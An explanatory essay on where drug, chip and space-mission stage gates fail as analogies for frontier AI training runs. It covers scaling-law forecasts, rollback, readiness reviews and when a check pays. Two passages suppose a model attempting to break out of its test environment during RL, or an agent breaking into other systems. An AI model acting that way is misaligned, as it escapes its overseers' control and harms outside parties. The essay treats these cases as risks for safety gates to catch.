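# Where drug, chip and rocket stage-gate analogies break down for frontier AI training runs

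## What stage gates do, and what a training run consists of

A stage gate is a decision point between project stages where named people use stated evidence to decide whether to continue, hold, rework or stop the project. Drug developers, chip designers and space agencies use stage gates because each stage tends to cost more than the last and some mistakes are permanent. Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general models at a given time, make commitments that look similar. One training run can occupy many thousands of processors for months, and the resulting model may endanger people outside the project. Proposals for governing these runs therefore often start from the practices of one of the older fields.

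Five features of training complicate the comparison. The team saves copies of the model during the run and can go back to them. It can monitor the model's error throughout. It can forecast the results of a large run with formulas fitted to small ones. It doesn't need a regulator's approval to start. And another run usually follows soon, which gives the team a chance to correct what went wrong. Each feature matters for only some mistakes, so how much it complicates the comparison depends largely on which mistake a gate is meant to prevent.

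### Cooper's stage-gate model

The term "stage-gate" comes from Robert Cooper, a management scholar at McMaster University in Canada, who first used it in print in 1988. Cooper (1990), in *Stage-gate systems*, presented the method as a tool for managing new products. According to Bergmann and Smolnik's review of how the model evolved, *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, he based it on studies of firms that had brought new products to market and firms that had failed to. Cooper describes the first generation of such processes, in the 1960s, as based on NASA's, so space missions are a source of the model as well as an example of it.

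In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper describes the current version. It starts with a search for ideas, followed by five stages: a quick concept study, a business case, development, testing, and launch. There is a gate before each stage. The project team brings deliverables agreed on in advance, such as test results and an updated plan. Gatekeepers, the senior managers who control the money and staff for the next stage, judge whether the project is ready and worth the money. They then choose Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. A Go comes with a budget, a headcount and the date of the next gate, so that every approved project has the means to proceed.

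The reason for the sequence is financial. Cooper compares it to five-card stud poker, in which the bets rise as the players learn more about the cards. Bergmann and Smolnik describe it in terms of options, where the firm buys an inexpensive right to look further and then decides whether to pay for more. A gate is therefore of little use unless the last stage has produced new information and the next one requires a new commitment.

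Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, write that the early gates were deliberately biased towards keeping bad projects from consuming scarce capital. A gate with that purpose is a spending gate, which keeps a firm from wasting money and time on a project that will fail. A safety gate is meant to prevent harm to people or systems outside the project. One meeting can serve as both. If gatekeepers pass a hopeless product, their own firm loses money and time, but if they pass a dangerous one, much of the harm falls on people who were not at the meeting. Managers who answer for a budget have less reason to consider that harm.

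It is hard to establish how well spending gates work. Cooper cites surveys in which 88% of US firms that develop new products, and about 54% of firms worldwide, used stage gates or something similar, and he says that development times often fell by 30%. But he has a commercial interest in the method, which is a registered trademark, and firms that adopt formal processes may differ from the rest in other ways. Cooper and Zhao report that only 30% of the projects that firms approve for development succeed in the market, and an older benchmark that Bergmann and Smolnik cite found an average of about 60%, but neither number isolates the effect of the gates.

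Cooper and Zhao respond by arguing that where a firm can build and test quickly, gatekeepers should grant a conditional Go, with further tests attached, unless there is a good reason to stop. They also want managers to hold a gate review whenever live figures turn bad, without waiting for a scheduled date, though they could find no dashboard that supplies such figures for product development. A training team already has one live figure, the model's measured error. Loch and Si (2023), in *Moving Beyond Stage-Gate Project Management*, find that stage gates suit incremental improvement better than attempts at something fundamentally new, for which BMW and Air France turned to other methods, some of them built on iteration and experiment.

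Both arguments work best where a mistake does little enough harm that people can learn from it. That is often true of money spent on part of a training run, but it is a poor assumption about the release of a model that could help someone build a weapon. Spending decisions carry a danger too. Cooper and Zhao take from critics of fast iterative development the concern that a project can become a "perpetual-go machine" that advances from sprint to sprint while nobody reconsiders whether it should exist.

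### How a drug, a chip and a space mission move forward

A drug starts as one of tens of thousands of candidates, and early research takes three to six years, according to *Drug Approval*, a case study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before testing the drug in people, the developer must file an application with animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans, which the agency has 30 days to review, according to *Step 3* of the FDA's guide to clinical research. Phase 1 trials give the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find tolerable doses and acute side effects. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and as long as two years. Phase 3 takes 300 to 3,000 people and one to four years, and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25 to 30% from Phase 3, according to the guide. The agency can also impose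 a clinical hold, which delays a trial or stops one under way until the developer has dealt with the cause, according to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. After the trials, the developer applies to sell the drug. The FDA's *Step 4* gives reviewers 6 to 10 months to examine a complete application, and a senior official then decides whether to approve the drug. In February 2026, the agency's leaders said they would generally require one pivotal trial, ending a two-trial standard from the 1960s, BioPharma Dive reported. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for the industry. The figure for 2024 was 8.9 years, and Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) attributes part of the delay to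 the gaps between trials, when companies make decisions and prepare the next phase.

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen steps from planning a chip to producing it in volume. Managers approve a feasibility study. Engineers write code that describes the chip's behaviour, and verifying the design can take up to 70% of the project's effort. At an agreed point they freeze the code, then accept only bug fixes that pass a strict review. Software turns the code into a physical layout, and a final signoff covers timing, power and manufacturing rules. The team then releases the finished design to the factory, which is called tape-out. Any later change needs new masks (the stencils that print the circuit). One set of advanced masks costs tens of millions of dollars, and the wafers then spend three to four months in the factory. The first version rarely goes into production,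 so most projects need a respin, in which the chip is manufactured again to correct faults, and each respin adds months. Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education*, follow the same sequence on a small scale with students at five European universities, who design separate blocks of a shared chip. They found that the whole chip can fail even when a block passes its own simulation, and they keep backup designs ready for any block that is not fit for manufacture by the tape-out deadline. *SynFuzz* (2025), a paper on faults in chip-design software, notes that testing costs more after manufacture and engineers can observe less of what happens inside the chip.

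NASA, the US space agency, divides a mission into lettered phases that cover concept studies, preliminary design, final design and construction, assembly and testing up to launch, and operations and shutdown. The phases are separated by Key Decision Points, where a named official can approve the next phase, send the project back for more work, or end it. Engineering reviews inform these decisions, and for larger missions a board of outside experts also assesses the project. The most important decision follows preliminary design, when NASA formally commits to a cost and a schedule before spending most of the construction money. Shortly before launch, NASA holds a flight readiness review. A readiness review is a formal check, just before an expensive commitment, that the team has tested everything needed and resolved the open faults. After ignition, few choices remain. Safety officers can destroy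 a rocket that strays off course, and controllers can send new software to a spacecraft, but they can almost never repair its hardware.

### The parts of a frontier training run

A training run is one continuous use of a computing cluster to produce or further train a model, and a frontier model usually takes several runs. Developers begin by testing data mixtures, model designs and settings on models a fraction of the final size. The first long phase is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Pretraining has traditionally taken most of the computing time, but later phases now take a growing share.

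The team monitors pretraining through the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. The model reads text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 raises the geometric mean of q from about 13.5% to about 15%. Engineers plot the loss as a curve, and a sudden jump can alert them within minutes that something has gone wrong. The curve gives little direct information about what the model can do with tools or how it will behave when someone tries to misuse it.

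A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state from which training can continue. It holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training algorithm's running statistics, and the position in the data. Rollback means returning a run to an earlier checkpoint and continuing from there. It doesn't recover the computing time used since that checkpoint or undo anything the model did outside the cluster in the meantime.

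A scaling law is a formula fitted to smaller runs that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Developers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents from small runs, then put in the N and D of the planned run and read off the loss it should reach. Returns diminish: if α were 1/3, a model would have to be eight times as large to halve the term A/N^α. Compute enters through N and D together, since the arithmetic needed for training grows roughly with their product.

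After pretraining, the company puts the model through one or more reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives a reward for success. A typical task is to repair a program until its tests pass. Because the model acts on computers while it trains, an RL run can cause harm before the company has released anything. Staff then use the model internally, for example to write the company's code, before the company releases it. The company can withdraw the model later if it serves it only from its own machines, but not if it publishes the weights.

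These phases overlap. Engineers test intermediate checkpoints, colleagues may work with an early version while RL continues, and experiments for the next model start before the current one is released. Drug law sets the main gates in a trial programme, but an AI company has to choose where to put gates in a training run and who decides whether it can proceed.

### Where the comparison breaks

The essay *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, is a typical use of the drug analogy. It roughly estimates that 50 to 90% of drug development spending goes to quality and safety, compared with low single-digit percentages at AI companies, and notes that AI has no settled path to approval. The drug figure includes failed candidates and trials that also test whether the drug works, so much of that money pays for spending gates. The essay also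 points out that drug trials look for harm to the patients who take the drug and were not designed to find out what a malicious person could do to others with it. Such misuse is a large part of what a safety gate for AI has to assess.

The table compares the fields on the features that determine how useful a gate is. The entries for missions and training are typical ranges, and some projects fall outside them.

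| | Drug | Chip | NASA mission | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the next stage | About $4M for a Phase 1 trial and $20M for Phase 3, with wide variation (*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*) | Tens of millions of dollars for one advanced mask set (Wong and colleagues) | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars to build a large mission | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a large run |
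| Duration | Several months to four years per phase (FDA) | Three to four months in the factory (Wong and colleagues) | Years to build, minutes to launch | Weeks to months |
| Reversibility | The developer can stop a trial but cannot undo an injury | New masks needed; software can work around some faults | Rework possible before launch, very little after | Rollback restores the model; spent compute, outside actions and published weights are beyond recall |
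| Visibility of results | Mostly hidden until the trial ends, apart from safety reports and planned interim looks | None in the factory, limited afterwards (*SynFuzz*) | Extensive in ground tests, by radio in flight | Loss visible throughout; abilities and behaviour only when someone tests for them |
| Predictability | Poor: about a third of drugs get past Phase 2 (FDA) | Good for each block, weaker for the whole chip | Good for proven parts, weaker for new combinations | Good for loss, weaker for abilities and behaviour |
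| Who can refuse | The company, an ethics board, the regulator | The company; the factory, if a layout breaks its rules | NASA's deciding official; launch safety officers | The company |

Drug development, chip design and rocketry differ from one another about as much as any of them differs from AI training. AI training has no regulator, which separates it from drug development but not from chip design, where no regulator approves a tape-out. Chip companies check exhaustively anyway because they pay for the masks. This self-interest can sustain a spending gate, but it gives much weaker support to a safety gate, since outsiders bear the harm.

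The fields also differ in whether anyone can see results partway through. Many drug trials have interim looks, at which an independent board examines the results so far. A training run's loss curve differs from this mainly in how often the results arrive and who sees them. A chip being manufactured provides no comparable interim results. Some companies develop rockets through repeated test flights and expect to lose the early ones, which is close to the way one training run informs another, but a one-off probe to an outer planet has no successor that could use its lessons.

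The analogy therefore breaks down at a different point for each field. With drugs, it breaks down first over outside approval and forecasting, with chips over reversing a step, and with a single space mission over both reversing a step and trying again. A practice that makes sense in one of these fields needs a new justification in training, one that accounts for the practice's drawbacks.

### When a check pays

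Every check takes time and money, and some checks stop good projects. Let p be the chance that the run is bad, and d the chance that the check catches a bad run and somebody acts on it. L is the damage avoided by stopping in time, in money or in harm; it has nothing to do with the loss curve. On the other side, c is the cost of the check including delay, f is the chance of a false alarm over a good run, and V is the value lost by stopping a good run. With probability p·d the check saves L. With probability (1−p)·f it throws away V. The team pays c every time. So the check pays when

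p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·V

As an invented example, suppose a check before an irreversible commitment has p = 0.2, d = 0.7, L = $200 million, c = $10 million, f = 0.05 and V = $300 million. The left side is 0.2 × 0.7 × 200 = $28 million, and the right side is 10 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 300 = $22 million. The check therefore saves a net $6 million on average.

That margin is easy to lose. If a reliable forecast brought the chance of a bad run below about 16%, the same check would no longer be worth its cost. Delay can also raise c. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay in today's race for AI chips costs billions of dollars. The value of d depends on people as much as on tests. If managers override half of all warnings, true and false alike, d falls to 0.35 and f to 0.025. The comparison then becomes 14 against 16, and the company would do better to cancel the check.

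Rollback lowers both L and V. If the team can return to a recent checkpoint, a bad run wastes less, and a good run stopped by mistake can resume. If L falls to $40 million and V to $10 million, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 10.4. The $10 million check is then no longer worth running, and a check would have to cost less than $5.2 million to be worthwhile.

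Cheap reversal also makes a more sensitive alarm worthwhile. Suppose such an alarm raises d from 0.7 to 0.9 and f from 0.05 to 0.15. Under the original stakes, it avoids another $8 million in damage but loses another $24 million in good runs stopped. With rollback, it avoids another $1.6 million and loses another $0.8 million. A team that can resume from a checkpoint can afford to pause often, provided each pause is short.

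This holds only if rollback can restore everything counted in L. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an undetected bad run has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage outside the company, through an agent that breaks into other systems or a release that nobody can recall. That adds $100 million to L. With L at $140 million, the comparison is 19.6 against 10.4, and the $10 million check pays for itself again, even though the team can still roll back the model. These numbers are also the hardest to estimate, because a company has many past runs that show how much compute is wasted and few or none that show how likely or damaging a rare catastrophe is. If its managers count only what the company itself stands to lose, they will leave L at $40 million and skip the check.

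## Forecasting a large run from small ones

A developer can lower the chance of a bad run by using a scaling law to forecast the result before committing a large cluster. If the predicted result is poor, the developer can cancel the run after spending a small part of the money. If such forecasts were reliable enough, developers could go straight from small experiments to the full-size run and skip the intermediate trials that other fields pay for.

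### How developers build a forecast

Researchers call the series of small models behind a forecast a ladder. The models share a recipe, meaning the architecture, data mixture and training method. The number of training tokens usually grows in rough proportion to model size. At each size, the team tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). It keeps the best result, measured on text that the models did not see in training.

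The team then fits the scaling law to these results. Software starts from many guesses for the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) and adjusts each guess until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. The usual measure of closeness, the Huber loss, penalises large misses less than squared error does, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. The team writes down its forecast for the planned run before launch. Without that record the forecast can't be tested, because it is easy to fit a curve to a result one already knows.

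*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that tuning matters more than any other step. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validated them on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested them at 268 million. With 4 hyperparameter configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law emerged at 64 configurations but extrapolated poorly, and at 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tunes too little will therefore tend to underrate its smallest models most, which can make the curve look steeper than it is and the forecast too optimistic.

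Other choices, such as how to count parameters, matter less than the long debate over them suggests. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable scaling law each time, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the constants of a well-known law barely change under three ways of counting. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run, however, cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. The search itself takes relatively little compute. If tokens grow in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

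### A worked forecast

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, at the size and token count that their results favoured. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. The original software had stopped before it reached the best fit, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The corrected law is

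loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the best ratio under the corrected law. N^0.3478 is about 10,844, so the model-size term is 482.01/10,844 = 0.044. D^0.3658 is about 52,475, which makes the data term 0.040. The forecast loss is 1.817 + 0.044 + 0.040 = 1.901. The constants apply only to DeepMind's data, tokens and recipe, so a company would have to fit its own.

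The table applies the corrected constants and DeepMind's original ones, before rounding, to four runs. Compute is the approximate number of arithmetic operations, 6 × N × D.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Loss, corrected law | Loss, original law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10^19 | 2.806 | 2.804 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.252 | 2.240 |
| 40 billion | 800 billion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.008 | 1.963 |
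| 400 billion | 8 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.901 | 1.827 |

The two laws' loss predictions differ by 0.002 at 400 million parameters, where DeepMind had data, and by 0.074 at 400 billion. Under the corrected law, doubling both parameters and tokens from there would quadruple the compute and lower the loss by only 0.018, much less than the difference between the laws. The choice of law would also change how large a model the company builds and how much data it uses. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20.

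A forecast therefore needs an error band. The standard error of the floor E alone is 0.03 in the corrected fit, more than a third of the 0.084 gap between the forecast and the floor. The errors in the five constants are linked, so combining them as if they were independent would give the wrong band. It is better to draw many random samples from the ladder's results, refit the law to each, and measure how much the forecasts vary. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted theirs 4,000 times. The original study reported an interval for one derived quantity so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

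Even this method can understate the uncertainty, because very different constants may fit the same data about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for laws that matched the data from four published ladders at least as well as the law the standard software returned. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute on each ladder. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of these extreme laws may be implausible on other grounds, and the factors are large partly because the curve is so flat at that scale that a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. But the standard software returns only one law and doesn't indicate that others fit as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a slower algorithm that searches the whole permitted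 range of constants and proves how far the forecasts can differ.

The formula is an approximation. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, analyse why measured curves bend away from a single power law at realistic sizes. Adding terms to fit the bend doesn't necessarily help, because the extra constants are hard to estimate separately from a narrow range of small models, and noise in the data then causes large errors in forecasts for larger models. Lourie and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the simple formula, where ladders built from separate samples of runs agreed near the data but gave widely different floors. Their accurate test forecast was for a model only about eight times the size of the largest one in the fit.

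### From loss to skills

OpenAI made the method famous with two forecasts about GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report on the model, OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also forecast the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. Outsiders could not repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training data.

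In 2024, Meta gave more detail about how it forecast Llama 3 from a ladder of smaller models, which had 40 million to 16 billion parameters and used at most 10^22 operations per run. For the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the fit gave a size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. Meta also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It first related compute to the probability that a model gave to the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into a score. The forecast was slightly too low, but still a strong result given that the final run used 3,800 times the compute of the largest ladder run. However, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the second step, and these were larger than the ladder models and so gave evidence closer to the target.

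The two-step method still works in favourable cases. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used a similar method to predict a score of 0.3837 for a larger model left out of the fit, and the measured score was 0.3865. This score was an average over 17 selected tasks, which lets errors on single tasks partly cancel.

Performance on single tasks is harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend. Results for the same task also varied between experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend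 in another's, though the groups had used several of the same training corpora. The 39% therefore applies to one collection of models, judged against one simple type of curve, and could be different for another collection. A company can't assume that the skill it wants is predictable without checking.

A forecast's reliability also depends on how close the small runs are to the target in compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts of how often a model solves school mathematics problems when it has to write out an answer. They used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and predicted the performance of the model trained with the most compute from those trained with less. Forecasts based on compute became reliable only when the fit included a model trained with at least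 about 1% of the target's compute. When they gave each model 10,000 attempts per problem, that threshold rose to about 3%. Meta's ARC forecast spanned a larger gap in compute, but ARC is a multiple-choice test, which is less demanding than writing out a solution.

A company can also learn from other developers' models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics the boundary kept rising, because developers were getting more out of the same compute. But the checks covered only the range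 of compute that the two periods shared, so they show that the relationship lasts over time but not whether it extends to larger runs. The researchers acknowledge that a new architecture or training recipe could also move the boundary.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

RL runs need a different formula, since their usual measure of progress is the share of tasks the model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve:

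pass rate = start + (ceiling − start)/(1 + (H/C)^s)

C is the compute used so far, H is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters. It closely predicted the pass rate on held-out problems, from the same collection as the training problems, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

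A forecast of this kind uses the beginning of a run to predict the rest, so it can help a company decide whether to continue the run but not whether to start it. Shorter pilot runs can inform the decision to start, but they can be misleading. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that looked better at small compute could end up worse at large compute, and that some design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. They also found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast for one recipe may therefore fail after a seemingly minor change.

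*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests forecasts on a wider range of skills. Researchers ran RL on one model with mathematics problems and on another with mathematics and programming, fitted two curves to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. One curve was S-shaped, and the other assumed that every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the second curve, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

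RL forecasts have spanned more compute outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) predicted results across up to two orders of magnitude of compute in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. A game gives the agent a fixed world and a clear score, whereas a company training a language model to use computers keeps changing the tasks and how it grades them. The language-model tests reach only about two to three times the compute used in the fit, so for now small pilots give a company much less basis for committing to a huge RL run than to a huge pretraining run.

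### Animal studies, chip simulation and ground tests

Drug developers also use cheap tests to predict expensive ones, choosing the first human dose from animal studies. They usually take the highest dose that did no harm in animals, convert it for human body size and divide it by a safety factor, often ten. This works for damage that depends on the dose and on biology that people share with the animals, but it can miss reactions specific to humans. In a London trial in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody at about one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in monkeys. Animal studies are even less reliable for predicting whether a drug will work, which is one reason so many drugs fail in Phase 2.

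Chip simulation is more exact. It can show what the circuit will compute for any inputs that engineers try, and other software estimates the circuit's timing and power use. But there are far too many input sequences to try them all. In 1994, Intel sold Pentium processors with several entries missing from a table used for division. The error affected only rare pairs of numbers, and Intel's tests had not caught it.

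Rocket engineers fire an engine on a stand to measure its thrust, temperature and vibration. They learn a lot about the engine this way, but less about the complete vehicle in flight. The first Ariane 5 broke up in 1996, about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had a good record, but the new rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. Engineers had not tested the guidance unit with the new flight path.

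In each field, the early test missed a problem because it left out something present in real use, such as a human immune system, a rare pair of numbers or a faster flight path. A ladder of small models has the same weakness whenever the large run introduces something those models lacked. Its advantage is a numerical forecast with an error range, which the team can check against the actual loss soon after the large run begins. Drug developers and rocket makers also follow their early tests with a limited trial of the real thing, in a few volunteers or on a test flight, and an intermediate training run has a similar role.

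### When an intermediate run is still worthwhile

The case for skipping the intermediate run is strongest when the company wants to forecast loss and has not changed its recipe. Its previous large model is then a data point near the target, so the company already has most of the information a new trial would provide.

A new architecture makes it harder to forecast a large run from small ones. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. They trained models with up to 134 million parameters. When they let each design have its own floor on loss, the older design appeared to win at sizes beyond those they had tested. When they assumed a common floor, the newer design stayed ahead. They chose the newer one because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune, which is reasonable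 but relies on judgement. A company that changes its training data also can't rely on loss to compare the new model with the old, because models with the same loss tend to have similar skills only if they learned from the same data.

Forecasts are least useful for unwanted behaviour. If small models are too weak to break out of a test environment, they all score zero, and there is no trend to extrapolate. Even if engineers see no breakout attempts in 3,000 test episodes on small models, the true rate could still be about 0.1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes). An RL run with a million episodes could then contain 1,000 attempts, even if the large model tried no more often than the small ones. A forecast of low loss may justify passing a spending gate but not a safety gate, which should, if anything, be stricter for a more capable model.

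An intermediate run also costs much less than the target run. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes about 1% of the compute. In the worked example, this is the run with 40 billion parameters, for which the two laws give losses of 2.008 and 1.963. Measuring the actual loss could probably show which law was closer. If the full run costs $200 million, the intermediate run costs about $2 million, and on a tenth of the processors it would take nine days instead of ninety. Ignoring false alarms, it pays for itself if it has more than a 1% chance of saving the whole $200 million. If rollback would limit the waste to $40 million, that chance has to exceed 5%. The chance will often exceed both figures when a company is using a new recipe, but it may not when the company is repeating a proven one. An intermediate run won't reveal faults that appear only when the full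 cluster runs together, so those need a separate readiness check.

Before launch, the team should write down the forecast loss, its uncertainty range, and the recipe and test text they apply to. It should list forecasts for particular skills separately, each with the compute of the nearest run that supports it, and note any skill for which there is no trend. Managers should also set a launch threshold before anyone sees the forecast. A sensible rule is to launch only if even the worse end of the range meets that threshold.

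Suppose, for example, that the company's current model has a loss of 1.93 on the same text, and the new run is worth its cost only if it reaches 1.91 or lower. The forecast of 1.901 meets that target, but its error band of 0.03 either way has an upper end of 1.931, which is no improvement on the current model. The managers should delay the full run and pay for the intermediate run first. If that result leaves the forecast unchanged and narrows the band to 0.005 either way, the upper end falls to 1.906 and the full run can proceed.

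## Checking readiness before the cluster is committed

A forecast gives the loss a run should reach if the team carries out its plan without mistakes. A readiness review is meant to find mistakes while most of them are still easy to fix.

### What the team fixes on the first day

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is one of the hardest choices to revise. The model learns separate weights for each token in the vocabulary, so a new tokenizer would make those weights useless. The team would also have to convert all its training text again. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk on training runs at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) warns that repeating this conversion for two trillion tokens can use up a project's whole allocation of computer time.

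The architecture is almost as hard to change, because a checkpoint stores weights for layers of a particular size and shape. The parallelism code divides the model and its data among thousands of processors. Engineers can convert a checkpoint to a different division, but by then a fault in the code may already have damaged the weights. The data plan is more flexible. Argonne trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 7.77 trillion tokens and changed the data mixture twice during training. But a team can't remove the effect of text already used in training without rolling back to an earlier checkpoint.

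Launching a run resembles tape-out more than the start of a drug trial. The main unknown in a trial is how the human body will respond, which developers can't learn by checking their own work. At tape-out and at the launch of a run, many of the possible faults are the team's own mistakes, so it can find them by testing.

The chip analogy breaks down soon after launch, because a training team sees its first results within minutes, while chip designers wait months for the factory. A fault that crashes the run on the first day wastes about a day. A fault that degrades the model without stopping the run wastes much more, because the falling loss can hide it. A readiness review should therefore focus mostly on these hidden faults and those that appear only at full scale.

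### How chip designers sign off a design

Chip sign-off varies by company, but the engineer in charge of each area usually confirms in writing that the results meet limits agreed earlier. For timing, engineers calculate whether every signal will arrive soon enough at the extremes of temperature and voltage. For layout, software compares the shapes the factory will print with the circuit the engineers designed. The team fixes any fault that could stop the chip from working. For a lesser fault, a manager can sign a waiver explaining why it is tolerable, for example because software can avoid it. A senior manager then releases the design. Many designers also scatter spare, unconnected gates across the chip so that they can later repair a fault by changing only the masks for the wiring.

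Even so, few chips work the first time. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, surveys engineers every two years with Wilson Research Group. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a first-silicon success rate of 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. Success means that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the findings, counts 320 participants who worked on such chips. If all of them answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, with a sampling error of roughly 2.4 percentage points either way. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design, so the rate for simpler chips may be higher. The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited people in the same way, but Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*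 explains that the surveys from 2007 to 2022 did not, so any longer trend is less certain.

Simulation misses so many faults partly because it is slow. In April, Siemens (2026) announced as a breakthrough that its equipment had captured trillions of cycles of an NVIDIA design within days. A finished chip running at 2 GHz completes a trillion cycles in just over eight minutes, so a few trillion equal less than an hour of real use.

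Testing parts separately also misses faults that appear only when the parts run together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips whose blocks all pass their own tests and whose software starts correctly in emulation, but which fail when workload, power and firmware interact. The survey can't establish why the success rate fell, and Siemens rejects any single explanation. Sign-off is still useful at a 5% success rate, since a chip with one fault that needs a respin is far better than a chip with fifty. But the low rate is a warning to a training team that has tested all its parts and never run them together.

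### NASA's reviews and the Challenger launch

In the last weeks before a crewed launch, NASA holds a flight readiness review chaired by a senior headquarters official. The managers of the rocket, spacecraft and ground systems each certify that their part is ready, and the heads of engineering, safety and crew health give their own opinions. The evidence includes test results, repairs of earlier faults, and differences from the last vehicle that flew. A fault can remain open if its owner commits to closing it before launch or persuades the chair that the remaining risk is tolerable.

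On launch day, the team follows launch commit criteria, which are written limits on conditions such as wind, lightning, tank pressure and engine temperature. If a reading falls outside its limit, the launch director holds the countdown. Engineers set the limits well in advance so that nobody has to debate them during the countdown.

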